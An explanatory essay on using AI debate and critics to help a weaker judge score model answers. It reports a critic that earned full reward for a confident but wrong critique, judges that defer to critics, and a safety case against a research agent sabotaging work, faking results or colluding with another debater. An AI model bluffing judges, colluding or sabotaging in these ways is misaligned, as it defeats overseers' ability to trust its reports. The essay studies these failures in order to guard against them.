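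Stronger critiques helped on some programming questions, where Bob could work out a case that the program got wrong. In one, Alice had guessed a formula for how many steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a network. In a weak critique, Bob tried small cases and decided that the formula matched them, but still called it almost certainly wrong. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In a stronger critique, Bob used the case of a walk that starts at the middle of three points in a row, where Alice's formula gives 6 steps, and said the right answer was 4. The judge's estimate fell to zero.

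The right answer is 5. The walk reaches one end on its first step and then needs four more on average to reach the other. Bob was right that the formula failed, but his arithmetic was wrong and the judge accepted it. In training, he would have received the full reward for that critique.

### Whether the critic knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues didn't train any models, but their results suggest when a critic would improve the reward. A critic helped in three of the five pairings, the ones where it recognised errors better than the judge did and the judge checked its claims. The stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so that advantage isn't enough by itself.

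Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal updated *When does debate help a weak judge?* in June 2026, adding three pairings on mathematics and reporting that debate helped in five of the eight pairings. That count compares debate with a judge who has read the system's defence of its own answer. In ordinary training the judge would read only the answer, which is a tougher comparison. Against that judge, debate was ahead by about 0.05 or more on a scale from 0 to 1 in four pairings, and about level or worse in the other four. In one of the mathematics pairings, the judge scored 0.682 after reading the system's defence, 0.746 after a debate and 0.750 after reading the answer alone.

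The judges also followed the critic closely, even when it was wrong. For one of the pairings that benefited, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of answers it labels correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. The questions the critic got wrong were probably harder, which explains some of the difference. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly accepting the critic's opinion without checking it.

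This works only while the critic gives an honest opinion. In this case, the critic was free to agree with Alice, and a commenter objected that it was more like an assistant for the judge than an opponent. Bob's behaviour in training suggests that a critic that earns 1 − *r* won't stay as helpful.

### A test to run before training

These results suggest some checks that a developer could make before paying for a training run.

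1. Collect several hundred problems with known answers, as similar as possible to the ones in training, and have the system answer them. Keep the natural mix of right and wrong answers.

2. Have the judge mark the answers alone, then have the critic mark them, then have the judge mark them again after reading the critiques. If the critic is no better than the judge alone, find a better critic. If the critic is better but the judge doesn't improve, the judge isn't making good use of the critiques.

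3. Show the judge false critiques of right answers. If it accepts 90 out of 100 right answers alone but only 50 after a confident false critique, the critic can expect to earn a lot by bluffing. Try a shorter limit, a rebuttal or a different judge.

4. Have the system write 20 answers to each problem, and compare the judge's favourites with answers picked at random. If the favourites are right less often, training on this judge will probably make the system worse.

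5. Keep some of the problems out of training and use them to test the system and the judge throughout. Stop if the judge's approval rises while accuracy falls, or if the judge starts rejecting right answers.

The first four checks can rule out a bad set-up, but the fifth is still needed because the others apply only to debaters that haven't yet learned to exploit the judge. If the real task has no known answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a stronger AI judge's answers instead and keeping that judge out of training. This method would miss any weakness that both judges share.

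### What a safety case requires of the judge

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and sends back a report. The main worry is that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. Their argument rests on four claims, each depending on the judge in a different way.

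1. **Training has taught the system to debate well.** Neither debater could gain much by changing strategy. The judge has to be consistent enough for the debaters to learn from its verdicts, and has to reward the right things, or further training will only make them better at winning dishonestly. The debaters must also be trying to win. Two that colluded could fool the judge, and one that avoided certain arguments would never learn to use them. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out. The best evidence so far is modest: when Kenton and colleagues matched Alice and Bob against versions of each other from slightly earlier and later in training, both seemed to have stopped improving after about 40% of the run, with no sign of going round in circles. That doesn't show they had found the best strategies.

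2. **A system that debates well is almost always right.** Imagine a debate that covers every possible argument and counterargument, with a judge ruling on each one. The claim is that this impossibly long debate would reach the truth, and that well-trained debaters give nearly the same answers at a fraction of the cost. It requires the human judges to have few systematic errors, the AI judge to stay close to the human ones, and the conclusions to survive the small errors that remain. Trial debates on questions with known answers could provide evidence about human errors, though nobody knows how few errors would be few enough. The debate must also defeat obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues rely on prover-estimator debate for this, though the later method by Li and colleagues has a stronger guarantee. Prover-estimator debate also lacks cross-examination, so a debater could still use a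 term in two senses.

3. **The system stays as honest in use as it was in training.** Developers would keep training it while it works, with every answer and action open to debate. The judge then has to rule on far more material, including kinds of research that didn't exist when anyone last tested it. People would need to keep comparing its verdicts with their own.

4. **The remaining mistakes can't add up to a disaster.** Buhl and colleagues assume the worst, that every mistake is as harmful as the system could make it. If the agent takes 10,000 actions and one in 1,000 is bad, it takes about ten bad actions. That is tolerable if sabotage needs 50 of them, but not if it needs five. The developer therefore needs a trustworthy upper limit on how often the judge lets bad actions through. The agent's final report also goes through several debates, and people use it only if it passes them all.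 If a false report has an independent 5% chance of passing each debate, it has a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing three. If it passes because of a weakness that the judge shows every time, the chance is still 1 in 20.

Buhl and colleagues say the argument isn't strong with current techniques, and they expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts to secure. The last two claims also fail wherever a few mistakes could be catastrophic, because further training would come too late to prevent the harm.

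The sketch also calls for a form of debate in which both sides do best by being honest. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, Bob didn't end up honest. They accept this because they would discard his critiques after training and use only Alice's first answer. But Alice and Bob were the same model, so the model a developer would release had also practised bluffing a judge. The experiment's accuracy figures count only whether Alice's final answers were right, so they can't show whether the bluffing had spread to her arguments for those answers.
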